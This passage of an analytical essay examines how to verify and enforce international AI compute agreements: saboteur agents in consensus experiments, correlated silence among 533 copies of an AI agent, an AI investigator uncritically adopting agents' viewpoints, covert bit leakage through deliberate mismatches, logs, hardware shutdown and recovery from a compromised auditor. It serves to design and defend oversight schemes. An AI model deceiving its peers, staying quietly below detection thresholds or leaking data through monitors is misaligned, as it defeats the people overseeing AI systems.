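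If each of the 533 agents had had an independent 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that none of them would do so was about 0.5%. The hundreds of copies did not provide hundreds of independent chances of a warning. We can't tell from the incident how much of this came from the shared model. Many of the agents faced impossible tasks, and all of them could read each other's messages, so similar circumstances and peer influence may explain part of it. Copies of an AI inspector in a monitoring scheme could easily face similar circumstances and influence each other too.

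The investigation had a similar weakness. There was too much material to read by hand, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. They found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They noticed no lies but could not rule them out. A scheme that uses AI to investigate AI should at least use a different model from the one under suspicion.

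### Experiments with dishonest AI agents

The theorems about liars assume that honest members follow the protocol exactly, but groups of AI agents that simply talk to each other often fail to agree even when all of them are honest. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on a number between 0 and 50 within 50 rounds. A result was valid only if an honest agent had started with that number. Only 41.6% of 600 runs without a saboteur succeeded. The larger of the two models succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%, but merely warning the larger model that some agents might be dishonest cut its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

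Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four dishonest agents to eight honest ones. The groups agreed on a valid number less often, mostly because they ran out of time, and they still rarely agreed on an invalid one. For a monitoring scheme, a stalled vote is safer than a false verdict because it could be treated as a reason to investigate. But this experiment had no true answer for the dishonest agents to hide, and they had to send everyone the same message.

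When there was a correct answer to find, lies could lead a group to a wrong one as well as delay agreement. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) tested groups of agents that had to recover a fact from evidence spread among them. False testimony reduced the share of votes for the truth by 51 percentage points and raised the share for a planted wrong answer by 44. Grok-4.5 did best of the models when witnesses were honest and worst when they were deceptive.

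Fixed rules can make up for some of the agents' poor judgment. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) repeated the number game with 15 honest agents and a growing number of saboteurs. The honest agents often failed to agree even when the group was large enough by the $3f+1$ rule. Anand and Pappas then added a filter that discards the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest proposals before each agent sees them, and agreement rose to about 100%. The filter also worked when they set $f$ to six and there were four saboteurs or fewer, which is useful because real schemes can only guess the number of saboteurs. However, these saboteurs pushed towards extreme values, which the filter removes, and Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a subtler saboteur could stay within the honest range. The agents also ran on a small model with 3 billion parameters, far weaker than those a scheme would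 use today.

The damage a saboteur can do depends heavily on how the other agents decide whom to believe. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested a group of four strong agents, two weak ones and one saboteur on common-sense questions. In one method, agents favoured others that reported high confidence, and the saboteur always reported complete confidence. The strong agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17%. When each agent instead scored the others' answers itself and ignored the worst, accuracy only fell from 83% to 82%. This test had only 30 questions, but on 100 maths problems accuracy fell from 81% to 50% with the first method and from 81% to 78% with the second. An auditor's rating of its own reliability should therefore carry no weight in a vote.

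Relying on a leader creates another weak point. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes how a series of dishonest leaders can repeatedly delay a vote, and how a majority may accept a leader's mediocre answer even when better ones exist. In its alternative, several evaluators score every answer and a kind of median combines the scores. The result remains reliable as long as most evaluators are honest.

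*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a different model can protect a group that already has a saboteur. Three agents answered hard maths problems and then revised their answers over five rounds. The researchers counted how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong on a problem that all the honest agents had got right at first.

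| Panel (Llama-3.1-70B unless stated) | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|
| Three honest copies | 13.6% |
| Two honest copies and one saboteur | 30.8% |
| One honest copy, one saboteur and an honest gpt-oss-120b | 6.1% |

When Nilayam and colleagues replaced one of the three honest Llama copies with an honest gpt-oss-120b, the honest agents' final accuracy rose from 42% to 71%. This result favours mixed panels, and it had the same direction with GPT-4.1 and on a set of science problems. The size of the benefit is harder to interpret, because gpt-oss-120b may be better at maths and its own answers count towards the honest agents' accuracy. A different model can also be the saboteur. When they replaced the honest Llama copy with a dishonest gpt-oss-120b, accuracy fell to 22%.

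### Two parties have no majority

Many of the most important agreements would have only two sides, such as the United States and China. The generals' problem is trivial for two, since a lone lieutenant has nobody to disagree with and can follow the order, but following it doesn't establish whether it was honest. If one side reports a match and the other a mismatch, the vote is tied. Requiring only one signature would let either side clear itself, and requiring both would give each side a veto.

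Adding seats does not change this if each government controls its own delegates. In a committee of four Americans and four Chinese with a quorum of five, neither side can pass a verdict alone and either can block one, as with two members. A third party could break the tie, but only if both sides trust it and neither can pressure it or supply its equipment. Even then, one compromised member out of three could side with a violator and outvote the honest side.

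A two-party scheme must therefore respond to disagreement with a halt or an inquiry, and its rules must specify what halts. If monitoring stops, a cheating Prover gains by causing disagreements. If the Prover's computers stop, a hostile Verifier can shut down a rival's data centre by reporting false mismatches. A fairer default is to withhold clearance for the disputed work, preserve the evidence, continue monitoring, and begin an inquiry with a fixed deadline. Neither side then gets what it wants just by disagreeing, although the delay still harms a Prover that needs clearance to release a model.

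Disagreements will also happen by accident. If each side's equipment makes one error in 10,000 comparisons and the scheme makes 1,000 comparisons a day, the two sides will disagree about once every five days. Halting a data centre each time would soon make the scheme intolerable, so a mismatch should first lead to a repeat of the check, and the data centre should be halted only if the disagreement persists.

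## Telling a violation from a malfunction and showing who is responsible

A mismatch that persists on repeated checks shows that something is wrong, but not who caused it. Detection means noticing that a record or a participant's behaviour departs from what the rules allow. Attribution means establishing which party caused the anomaly, and whether it did so deliberately or by accident. Proof for a third party is evidence that convinces someone who was not there and trusts neither side.

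A scheme can detect a problem without showing who caused it or whether it was deliberate. Suppose an auditor and a company compare their copies of an unsigned log and find that they differ. The auditor knows that she did not alter her copy, so she blames the company, but a regulator cannot tell whose copy was changed. If the company had signed the original, she could show the regulator that her copy matches what the company signed. The signature still would not show whether an employee changed the company's copy on purpose or restored the wrong backup.

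### Five explanations for one mismatch

Suppose a checking machine repeats a logged piece of inference and gets a different output. There are at least five possible causes.

| Cause | Example | A check that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware error | A cosmic ray flips a bit in memory | Repeat the check, since the error should disappear |
| Computation that does not repeat exactly | The chips added the same numbers in a different order | See whether the Prover's own machines also give varying results |
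| Mistaken declaration | An engineer logged the wrong software version | Try the other versions in use that day |
| Cheating by the Prover | The Prover logged a training run as customer traffic | Compare the log with power readings that the Prover does not control |
| Sabotage by the Verifier | The Verifier's machine reports a false mismatch | Repeat the check on a third party's machine |

Memory errors are rare. Baker and colleagues cite two studies, from 2011 and 2015, that found at most one and thirty memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation. Even at the higher rate, 100,000 devices would produce only about one error every two weeks. Memory errors are therefore unlikely to explain a long run of mismatches, although other hardware faults may be more common.

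A more plausible excuse is that repeating a computation doesn't always give exactly the same result. Some software caps large numbers, so the order of operations can matter. If the cap is 127, then 127 + 50 − 50 comes to 77 when the machine adds first, but 127 when it cancels the two fifties first. Some models also send requests to specialised sub-networks and use a less busy one when the best is full, so an answer can depend on what other customers asked at that moment. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to repeating inference and a remedy for each, such as recording random seeds and replaying whole batches of requests.

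A false alarm can also occur when every machine works correctly. To look for secret work, a Verifier can compare the chip-hours a data centre used with those its declared work needed. The Verifier has to assume that the Prover uses its chips efficiently. If it assumed low efficiency, an efficient Prover could finish the declared work early and use the spare hours in secret. Suppose the Verifier assumes that the chips run at 50% of their theoretical speed, but an honest, less skilled Prover achieves only 35%. The declared work then accounts for 35/50 = 70% of the chip-hours, and the other 30% looks like a hidden training run. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could help the Prover become more efficient.

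*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* separates three kinds of failed check. If the Prover cannot produce data that matches its earlier commitment, it has failed outright. This rule is sensible even if a broken disk is to blame, because keeping the data was the Prover's job. If the data match but the re-computation does not, the cause could be a false declaration, a technical problem or a disguised workload. If the two sides' evaluation computers disagree with each other, that disagreement needs investigating.

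### Budgets for faults

A hostile evaluation computer can leak one bit each time it deliberately disagrees, so *A system overview* proposes that the parties agree on a limit on faults and investigate any device that exceeds it.

The draft doesn't set a number for the fault budget, but the error rate from the previous section's example can help to set one. At one error in 10,000 comparisons and 1,000 comparisons a day, the Verifier's computer would cause about three honest faults a month. With a budget of eight faults a month, an honest computer would exceed the budget in about 0.4% of months.

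A hostile computer could use all eight. If the Verifier can see which of the month's 30,000 comparisons failed, the choice of comparisons also carries information, so the total leak can be much more than eight bits:

$$\log_2 \binom{30{,}000}{8} \approx 104 \text{ bits}.$$

This is negligible compared with a model's weights, but it is most of a 128-bit encryption key. If the facility released only a monthly count of faults, the leak would shrink to about 3 bits, but investigations could start weeks late. Every mismatch should still lead to a repeated check, even within the budget, because the Prover could get away with eight violations a month if nobody followed up eight mismatches.

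When two machines disagree about a long computation, a referee can find the error without repeating all of it. In *Verde* (2025), a method for checking machine-learning work done by outside providers, each machine commits to its intermediate states. The referee compares the states at the halfway point. If they match, the first difference is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the interval, so a computation of a million steps takes about 20 comparisons. It then reruns the step where the machines diverged and can prove that at least one of them performed it incorrectly. The method requires arithmetic that gives identical results on different hardware, and it can't show whether the faulty machine was broken or someone had tampered with it.

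### What one alarm is worth

Suppose that 2% of sites break the rules in a given month, and that an alarm goes off at 90% of those sites and at 5% of the compliant ones. Out of 1,000 sites, 20 break the rules and 18 of them set off the alarm. Of the 980 compliant sites, 49 also set it off. So 67 sites set off the alarm, and 18 of them, or about 27%, are breaking the rules.

If a second, independent instrument with the same error rates also sounds an alarm, the chance rises to

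$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9^2}{0.02 \times 0.9^2 + 0.98 \times 0.05^2} \approx 87\%.$$

If the second instrument stays silent, the chance falls to about 4%.

A second alarm adds little evidence if it has the same cause as the first. Suppose both instruments read the same log, in which an engineer recorded the wrong software version. After the first alarm, the second instrument may have a 90% chance of raising an alarm if there is a violation and an 80% chance if the first alarm was false. Because these chances are so close, a second alarm raises the probability of a violation only from 27% to about 29%.

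Rival states will also disagree about how likely a violation is before any alarm sounds. A Verifier that starts at 20% will be 82% sure of a violation after one alarm, while an ally of the Prover that starts at 0.2% will be 3% sure. Both can be reasoning correctly. The rules should therefore specify what evidence triggers each response, for example two alarms from instruments that share no data, so that the parties do not have to agree on how likely a violation is.

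The IAEA already compares three kinds of evidence: what a state reports, what inspectors collect, and other information such as news, satellite images and tips from other states (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). The agency's database of public sources takes in new material twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without the consent of any state or company. Its users would have to trace reports to their origin, because ten articles based on the same leak should count as one piece of evidence.

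### Logs that others can replay

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) presents a system for networks whose members do not trust each other. The system produces proof along with its alarms.

1. Each member logs every message it sends or receives. The hash of entry $k$ also covers the previous hash: $h_k = H(h_{k-1} \,\|\, s_k \,\|\, t_k \,\|\, H(c_k))$, where $s_k$ is the entry's number, $t_k$ its type and $c_k$ its content. Changing an old entry therefore changes every later hash.
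2. The sender of a message attaches a signed copy of its latest hash, and the recipient returns a signed receipt. Each now has evidence that the other logged the message.
3. Members pass these signed hashes on to the sender's witnesses, a small group of other members who check it. If the sender kept two versions of its log, the hashes will not fit into one chain.
4. The witnesses replay the log on a reference copy of the member's software. If the outputs differ from the logged ones, the member has broken the protocol.

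The system gives two verdicts. A member is *exposed* if there is proof against it that anyone can check. A member that fails to answer a request is only *suspected*, since the network may be slow, and it can clear itself by answering. Under the system's assumptions, no honest member is ever exposed, and none stays suspected forever.

Members must pass on signed hashes, which makes it harder for one to cover for another. Suppose a company sends an auditor a signed record of a breach, and the auditor gives the regulator a clean report. The auditor's witnesses will read her log and send the company's signed hash to the company's witnesses. If she left the record out of her log, a replay may not reproduce the report she issued. Haeberlen and colleagues guarantee only that the witnesses will expose or permanently suspect at least one of the parties, so they may catch the accomplice before the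 original culprit. Nobody will find a message between two dishonest members if it never affects an honest one.

The guarantees depend on several assumptions. At least one party among the member and its witnesses must be honest. To satisfy this, a scheme with $N$ members, a fraction $\varphi$ of them compromised, needs

$$\psi = \frac{\ln\!\left(1-(1-P_f)^{1/N}\right)}{\ln \varphi}$$

witnesses per member, where $P_f$ is the acceptable chance that some group of witnesses is entirely compromised. For 50 members, 20% of them compromised, and a 1% risk, this comes to 5.3, so six witnesses are enough. This assumes that the compromises are independent of each other.

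The software must also behave identically each time it runs. This is a serious obstacle for AI, because an honest company whose model gave a slightly different answer on replay would appear to have cheated. The witnesses can't check facts from outside the system. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. The witnesses also can't punish behaviour that defeats the purpose of the rules without breaking them.

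*TNIC* (2025) rebuilds PeerReview around trusted network cards, which reduces the number of messages. Each group of a member and its witnesses must still include at least one honest party, and rival states would have to agree on whose network cards to trust.

### Naming whoever breaks off

When dishonest members can take the result of a joint computation and quit, *identifiable abort* lets the honest members agree on the identity of one cheater, exclude it and start again. The excluded member still keeps what it has already learned. If five companies compute a total and four are dishonest, the computation can break off at most four times before only the honest company is left.

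In *Efficient Constant-Round MPC with Identifiable Abort and Public Verifiability*, Baum, Orsini and colleagues distinguish identifiable abort from *public verifiability*, which lets any outsider confirm the result or identify a cheater from values on a public bulletin board. The difference matters most when there are only two parties. If the United States and China run a computation and it stops, the honest side knows the other is responsible, but everyone else hears each side blame the other. With a bulletin board, outsiders can check the posted values and see who did not post.

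In *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort via Vindicating Release*, Cohen, Doerner and colleagues report that known methods of identifying a cheater are substantially slower than protocols that merely stop when they detect cheating, and propose a weaker guarantee. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025) adds a way to identify cheaters in computations for simple, linear machine-learning models. None of these protocols can identify a company that follows the procedure but enters false figures.

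### Which company's agent did it

AI agents increasingly pass tasks to agents run by other companies. If one of them causes harm, investigators need to know which company released the harmful output and who delegated the task. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes signed records for both. The software that hosts the agent signs a hash of each output with a key the agent never holds. When one company delegates a task to another, both companies sign the record of the delegation.

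Liu and Yu studied what happens if someone steals the child's key. If only the child signs, the thief can make it look as if any other company had ordered the task, because the parent's records are visible and nobody asks the parent to confirm. The forgery fails if the parent must sign too. With either design, the thief can still rewrite the record of later steps inside the child company.

The extra signature takes little time. In a test with 30 tasks, tasks took an average of 813 milliseconds with the two-signature records and 771 without any evidence. But the parent must be online to sign, and the delegation fails if the parent refuses or does not answer in time.

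The design doesn't cover the theft of both companies' keys, hosting software that signs false outputs, or a registry that lets attackers enrol themselves, and it lacks a working procedure for replacing keys. A valid signature also cannot show that an output was harmless, or that the agent wasn't following instructions hidden in a web page.

Several signed actions can contribute to one accident. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, combine signed records with a method for grading responsibility. An agent is culpable only if its own recorded conduct broke a duty and contributed to the harm. To test the contribution, the method reruns events without the suspect commands. If two commands were each enough to cause an accident, removing one changes nothing and removing both prevents it, so each gets a responsibility of 1/2. The formula is

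$$\rho = \frac{1}{|X|+|W|},$$

where $X$ is the smallest set of actions whose removal prevents the harm and $W$ is any set of other events that the test must hold fixed.

*Audita* never named a culprit in 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, while language models judging the same incidents always named one, even though the prompt explicitly allowed them to answer "NONE". This is a strong reason not to let an AI inspector accuse anyone from a transcript alone. *Audita*'s perfect scores on the simulated accidents are weaker evidence in its favour, because Du and Chen built that benchmark around the same theory of responsibility. When they changed only the standard of duty, the verdict on culpability changed in about 70% of cases, so investigators should always say which standard they applied.

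Du and Chen also prove a limit that applies to human investigators. Records can show that a participant fulfilled its duties, but if honest mistakes are possible, no standard based only on the records can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch everyone whose wrong output caused harm. If someone destroys evidence, *Audita* reports who wrote the missing records and treats the matter as uncertain. It assumes that nobody steals a key, whereas Liu and Yu studied key theft.

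### Agreed steps of disclosure

Technical evidence often fits several explanations, and the Prover may have to reveal more than it normally would to show which one is correct. Excusing every anomaly as a malfunction would weaken deterrence, but *A system overview* warns that the agreement will soon collapse if the Verifier treats every bug as a breach. The draft proposes that the parties agree beforehand on increasing levels of disclosure. It does not specify these levels, but Baker and colleagues suggest several.

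| Step | What the Verifier gets | Main cost to an honest Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The Prover's explanation | Staff time |
| Focused investigation | More samples, interviews and tests at the suspect site | Delay and disruption |
| More intrusive checks | More detailed test results, and eventually a look at the code | Some of its secrets |
| Precautionary pause | Assurance that declared machines are not continuing the violation | Lost computing time |

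A permanent commission of experts could handle the first step, as in arms control. During the intrusive checks, the Prover's own relevant employees can read its records first, and access can then widen gradually. The burden of a focused investigation also gives the Prover a reason to keep accurate records.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require a state to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. An Executive Council could then decide whether there was a violation. The drafters modelled part of this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention and chose short deadlines in the hope that other states would wait for a ruling before acting on their own.

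*A system overview* calls for every investigation to attribute the anomaly to either technical error or malice, which is a good aim but unrealistic if the evidence no longer exists. The rules should therefore allow a finding of "unresolved" and still hold the Prover responsible for losing records it was required to keep. Baker and colleagues note that the rules could make refusing to cooperate a violation itself, and that nuclear inspectors may presume that a refusal hides something worse. That presumption should be weaker if a government has forbidden the company to answer, and the inquiry should then turn to the government.

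Reporting duties can expose those who help a violator. Under one IAEA scheme, states voluntarily report exports and imports of uranium ore concentrate, so one country's figures can reveal a gap in another's. For AI, both the seller and the buyer could have to report every large sale of chips. If only the seller reports a sale, the buyer has to explain why it didn't. If neither reports it and an inspector later finds the chips, both have broken their duty to report, and the seller can't claim it wasn't involved.

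### Who may open an inquiry

Traditionally, a state that suspects a violation asks for a challenge inspection. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examined 99 verification mechanisms in arms-control agreements. International bodies ran 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms, but only 21% of all mechanisms. Negotiators apparently prefer a neutral body for the most adversarial inspections. The numbers are small, and they describe what agreements provide for, not how well the inspections worked.

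A right to accuse another state of a violation is useful only if states are willing to use it. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that challenge inspections tend not to happen when a great power backs the suspected violator, though they name no cases. Their 2026 proposal is for a global network that would gather data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, and unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection. States could still request inspections, but inspectors could act without an accusation from any state.

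Automatic triggers would also spare an accuser from revealing its intelligence sources, and an inspection would carry less stigma. The main difficulty is calibration, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave for later work. Suppose that a network checks 200 data centres every month with the 5% false-alarm rate used above. Even if every site complied, it would trigger

$$200 \times 12 \times 0.05 = 120$$

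inspections a year. The US–Russian missile treaties allowed at most 28. Requiring two independent alarms would reduce the number to six, but would catch only 81% of violations, compared with 90% for a single alarm. A Prover that knows the threshold can also stay just below it, and a hostile Verifier could fake anomalies to get its inspectors into a rival's data centre.

A state that makes an accusation risks its reputation, so it has some reason to check first. It can also act on an intelligence tip about a secret site that no instrument covers, as often happened under nuclear safeguards.

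The best arrangement would probably use both. An automatic alarm could start a request for clarification and extra sampling without a vote, since these steps place little burden on an honest Prover. States, auditors and employees could submit evidence that the instruments missed. Intrusive checks would need approval from an independent body because they expose secrets. To stop a powerful patron from blocking these checks, the rules could let one go ahead once two independent sources point to a violation, unless a large majority of members votes against it.

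## Limiting the damage and restoring the scheme

Once an inquiry identifies a compromised participant, the others have to work out what harm it could have done and how much they can repair. Both depend largely on how the scheme was designed. For example, a participant that only ever saw hashes has few secrets to leak, and a false verdict does less harm if someone still has the evidence behind it.

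### What one participant can do

The table lists the main harm that each participant could do alone in a scheme without safeguards.

| Participant | Learn | Forge | Block | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover | How the Verifier chooses its checks | Logs and declarations | Access to sites, staff and records | Disputes that delay a verdict |
| Verifier | Weights, code and customer data | Mismatches | Clearance for honest work | The shutdown of a rival's data centre |
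| Auditor | Whatever it sees on site | Passes and failures | A verdict that needs its signature | A needless inquiry |
| Supplier | Secrets on any machine with its backdoor | Attestations | Repairs and updates | The failure of many chips at once |
| Host government | Whatever its companies know | Company records, by legal order | Inspectors' entry and electricity | Orders to all its companies on one day |
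| AI inspector | Everything in the files it reads | Verdicts | Checks, by never reaching a conclusion | False alarms at every site that uses a copy |

Releasing as little information as possible from each check limits what a participant can learn. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a check that finds no problem releases only the hashes it covered, while a check that finds a problem can also point to the hashes of the suspicious data. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes of output could reveal an algorithm. They also compare human and AI auditors that design new tests as they work. Both kinds of auditor see confidential data, but the parties can wipe an AI auditor's memory afterwards.

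Separating recording from judging makes it easier to recover from forgery. Network taps hash traffic without interpreting it, so they can be very simple devices. Judging the evidence takes complex, programmable computers, which are easier to hack. But a hacked computer cannot change hashes that both sides already hold, so another computer can examine the same evidence again. A compromised tap does more lasting damage because nobody can re-check traffic that it never recorded. *A system overview* therefore suggests building each tap from several devices that come from different supply chains and compare their hashes.

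The third rule is that nobody should be able to act alone. If a verdict needs matching results from several computers, one hostile computer can't issue a false pass or start a shutdown. But any party whose agreement is required can then block the scheme by staying silent. The scheme should therefore include a procedure for when a party doesn't respond, such as giving an auditor's case to a substitute if the auditor misses a deadline.

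### Six layers and what they share

A scheme can also limit damage by checking the same claim in several ways. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. The Verifier must confirm that the Prover described its declared work accurately, that this work follows the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that no hidden data centres exist. A layer is a set of similar methods that covers all four tasks, so a complete layer could verify compliance by itself.

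| Layer | How it works | What it shares with other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips certify what they ran and may refuse forbidden work | Chip suppliers, if other layers use the same chips for re-computation |
| Network taps | Devices copy data that passes between chips | The Prover's site and the computers that analyse the data |
| Analog sensors | Power and other readings show whether declared work accounts for the chips' activity | The same site and possibly the same computers |
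| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Staff |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in employees' answers | Staff |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Staff, where it relies on informants |

Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent". That is a fair description of layers across the three families (chips, separate devices and people), but less so of layers within the same family.

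If the Verifier re-runs the Prover's work on the same type of chip, one backdoor from a supplier could defeat both on-chip certificates and re-computation. To avoid this, the Verifier could ask the Prover to convert its code for different hardware. Simulating the Prover's chips would also avoid the backdoor, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs about 10,000 times as much as running the work normally.

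Taps and sensors sit in the same building, and both may send their data to the same cluster for analysis. Taps far from the chips capture too little traffic to provide an independent guarantee, so they mainly support re-computation. The two layers of separate devices include two methods for dealing with hidden data centres, tracking chips from the factory to disposal and locking servers so that they won't run forbidden work. A scheme with only one of these methods has one defence against hidden sites, even if its designers count two layers. Locking chips doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone must first find the chip factories and older clusters, probably with satellite images and human sources.

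The three layers that rely on people can also fail together. If only a few loyal employees know a secret, neither whistleblowing nor interviews will reveal it, and intelligence agencies can rely only on hacking and intercepted messages.

Suppose each layer has a 50% chance of missing a violation. If all six fail independently, the chance that every layer misses it is $0.5^6$, or about 1.6%. If the layers in each of the three families always fail together, that chance rises to $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. A host government that controls the chipmaker, the site and the staff could raise it further. A designer should therefore ask, for each of the four tasks, which methods would still work if one supplier, one site or one group of employees failed.

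### Hardware that can refuse

Enforcement is the most dangerous power in the damage table. Other participants can correct a false report, but a false command can stop a country's data centres before anyone reviews it. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear monitoring, the IAEA verifies compliance and leaves enforcement to states, mainly by reporting to the UN Security Council. Some proposed AI hardware would both verify compliance and enforce it.

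The best-developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which three linked papers described in 2025. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a guarantee processor monitors how an AI chip is used, and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering and can permanently disable the chip if someone tries to break in. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* traces the idea to David Dalrymple, who imagined chips that would enforce agreed rules without reporting anything to anyone. The paper considers this unlikely to work, at least at first, because a chip cannot observe malicious intent and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check.

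In the third paper, Aarne and Petrie compare two uses of the hardware. In a report-only agreement, the chips produce evidence, but their owner can refuse to share it, and other states decide how to respond. In a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work, so no state can suddenly abandon the rules.

The report-only version gives governments little new power to abuse. Under the ruleset version, a state that secretly got around the rules on its own chips could veto any repair, which would keep its rivals restricted. If the rules need regular renewal, it might disable its rivals' chips by refusing to sign the renewal. Aarne and Petrie conclude that a report-only agreement would probably be more stable, provided it reduces the risks that motivated it.

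One intermediate design is a binding commitment, in which owners place their own chips under rules that they can't remove for a set period, while others confirm that the rules are in place. Baker and colleagues suggest chips that need regular licences. A few of the Prover's own chips would issue them, and the Verifier would see every licence but could not refuse one. A saboteur could still stop the whole system by destroying the licensing chips, so the Prover would need backups in secure places.

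A refusal can slow a chip instead of stopping it completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a RAND proposal in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a full shutdown is too drastic because it disrupts other work on the same system, and proposes slowing chips by degrees. Participants could also reverse a mistaken slowdown, but they could not recover a chip that had destroyed its own circuits.

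Most of this hardware does not exist. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across a chip, but leaves multi-party approval to future work and acknowledges that a flaw could block legitimate use. New chips take years to design, and replacing old ones takes longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of multi-party control over training runs. For now, schemes should plan to report violations and leave the response to their members.

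### Approval by several parties

Requiring several approvals for a remote shutdown is meant to stop any single government from using the hardware against a rival. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes this risk as the main objection to remote shutdown, because many states would refuse to give one party that much leverage.

How well this works depends on whether the approvals permit an activity or stop it. Suppose five governments can issue licences, and each has an independent 10% chance of being hostile. If a chip needs all five licences to run, any hostile government can stop it, and the chance that at least one is hostile is

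$$1-0.9^5 \approx 41\%.$$

If any one licence is enough, the chip stops only if all five governments refuse, and the chance that all five are hostile is 0.001%. Aarne and Petrie suggest this second arrangement to protect against abuse. But a violator then needs a licence from only one government to keep its chips running, and if hostile governments help violators, the chance that at least one will provide it is again 41%.

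Aarne and Petrie outline a system for changing the rules themselves, in which all approvers must sign each update. Each update expires after a limited time, such as three months, but a majority can extend it if the approvers can't agree on the next one. There are two main objections to this system.

The first is delay, because more approvers take longer to agree while AI changes quickly. A new restriction has to wait for the approver least worried about the risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory as an unsolved problem.

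Deadlock is more serious, because chips lock when their update expires. If an extension needs signatures from two of three approvers, any two can refuse to sign until the third gives in. Allowing a single approver to extend the rules prevents this but makes cheating easier. A state could approve stricter rules in public, then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If asked why some chips never reported the new rules, it could claim those chips were lost in transit.

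Dropping the veto removes these deadlocks but lets a majority abuse its power. If an update needs nine of twelve votes and one state holds three, the others can pass a rule that slows the type of chip that state uses most. The state would need a fourth vote to block the rule. Major states would probably insist on enough votes to block updates, which would bring back the risk of deadlock.

A baseline ruleset would make deadlock less damaging. When an update expired, chips would still run small jobs and models the approvers had already accepted as safe, instead of locking completely. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very difficult to build into early versions.

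### An auditor compromised for six months

Suppose a scheme learns on 1 December that one of its audit firms has secretly worked for a Prover since 1 June. There is no established procedure for this. *A system overview* leaves investigations out of scope, and Baker and colleagues do not examine which institutions should run verification, but their designs suggest what the scheme could do.

The scheme should suspend the firm the same day, without waiting for the inquiry to prove who was responsible. Before doing so, it should warn anyone who reported a violation through the firm, since the Prover may now know their names. The taps keep recording during the suspension, so checks may be late but the evidence will have no gap.

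**Revocation of keys.** The scheme then announces that nobody should accept the firm's signature. The best starting date for the revocation is somewhat before 1 June, in case the compromise began earlier than the inquiry believes. Starting on 1 December would leave six months of doubtful verdicts valid, while revoking everything the firm ever signed would invalidate years of sound work. Whoever holds the key could still sign a new verdict and backdate it to March, so participants should accept an old verdict only if a public log recorded it before the cut-off.

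**Choosing verdicts to reopen.** Suppose the firm took part in 1,200 verdicts after the cut-off. Other auditors reached the same result on their own computers for 900, and the other 300 rested on the firm's signature alone. Those 300 should be reopened first, including the failing verdicts, because the firm may have falsely accused one of the Prover's rivals. The 900 are more reliable, unless the firm also supplied the evidence the other auditors used.

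The Verifier should draw a new random sample from all the commitments of the past six months, not just re-examine the records that the firm selected. If the firm told the Prover in advance which records it would choose, those records would be clean. The Verifier can also check the new sample with software that did not exist in June, so a violator would have had to anticipate how later tools might expose it. *A system overview* treats this as a major advantage of keeping old records.

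The Prover must still have the data. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies might protect privacy by keeping some records for only a few days when no discrepancy appears. Even if the Prover keeps everything for 30 days, about five of the six months of data are already gone. The remaining hashes can be used to check whether a file is the original, but not to recreate it.

The cost of storage is a poor reason to delete the records. Baker and colleagues roughly estimate that storing them for a month adds on the order of 0.01% to the cost of running a large model, and by the same calculation six months would add about 0.1%. Privacy is a better reason. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier pick hashes at random and the Prover keep only the matching data.

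Suppose that the Prover logs 10 million segments in six months and keeps a random 10,000. If 0.1% of the segments contain forbidden work, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

$$1-0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 99.995\%.$$

A small archive can therefore preserve most of the ability to detect a long violation, though it can't settle a dispute about a particular record. Someone other than the auditor must choose the sample. As with any sampling, they must choose it only after the Prover has committed to the records it covers.

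Different missing records prevent different steps:

| Missing record | What becomes impossible |
|---|---|
| A public log of verdicts | Telling genuine old verdicts from backdated ones |
| The names of the other auditors on each verdict | Reopening only the doubtful verdicts |
| The Prover's original data | Re-checking the content |
| Commitments from the time | Showing that the Prover has not rewritten the data |
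| Weights, software versions and batch sizes | Repeating the computation exactly |
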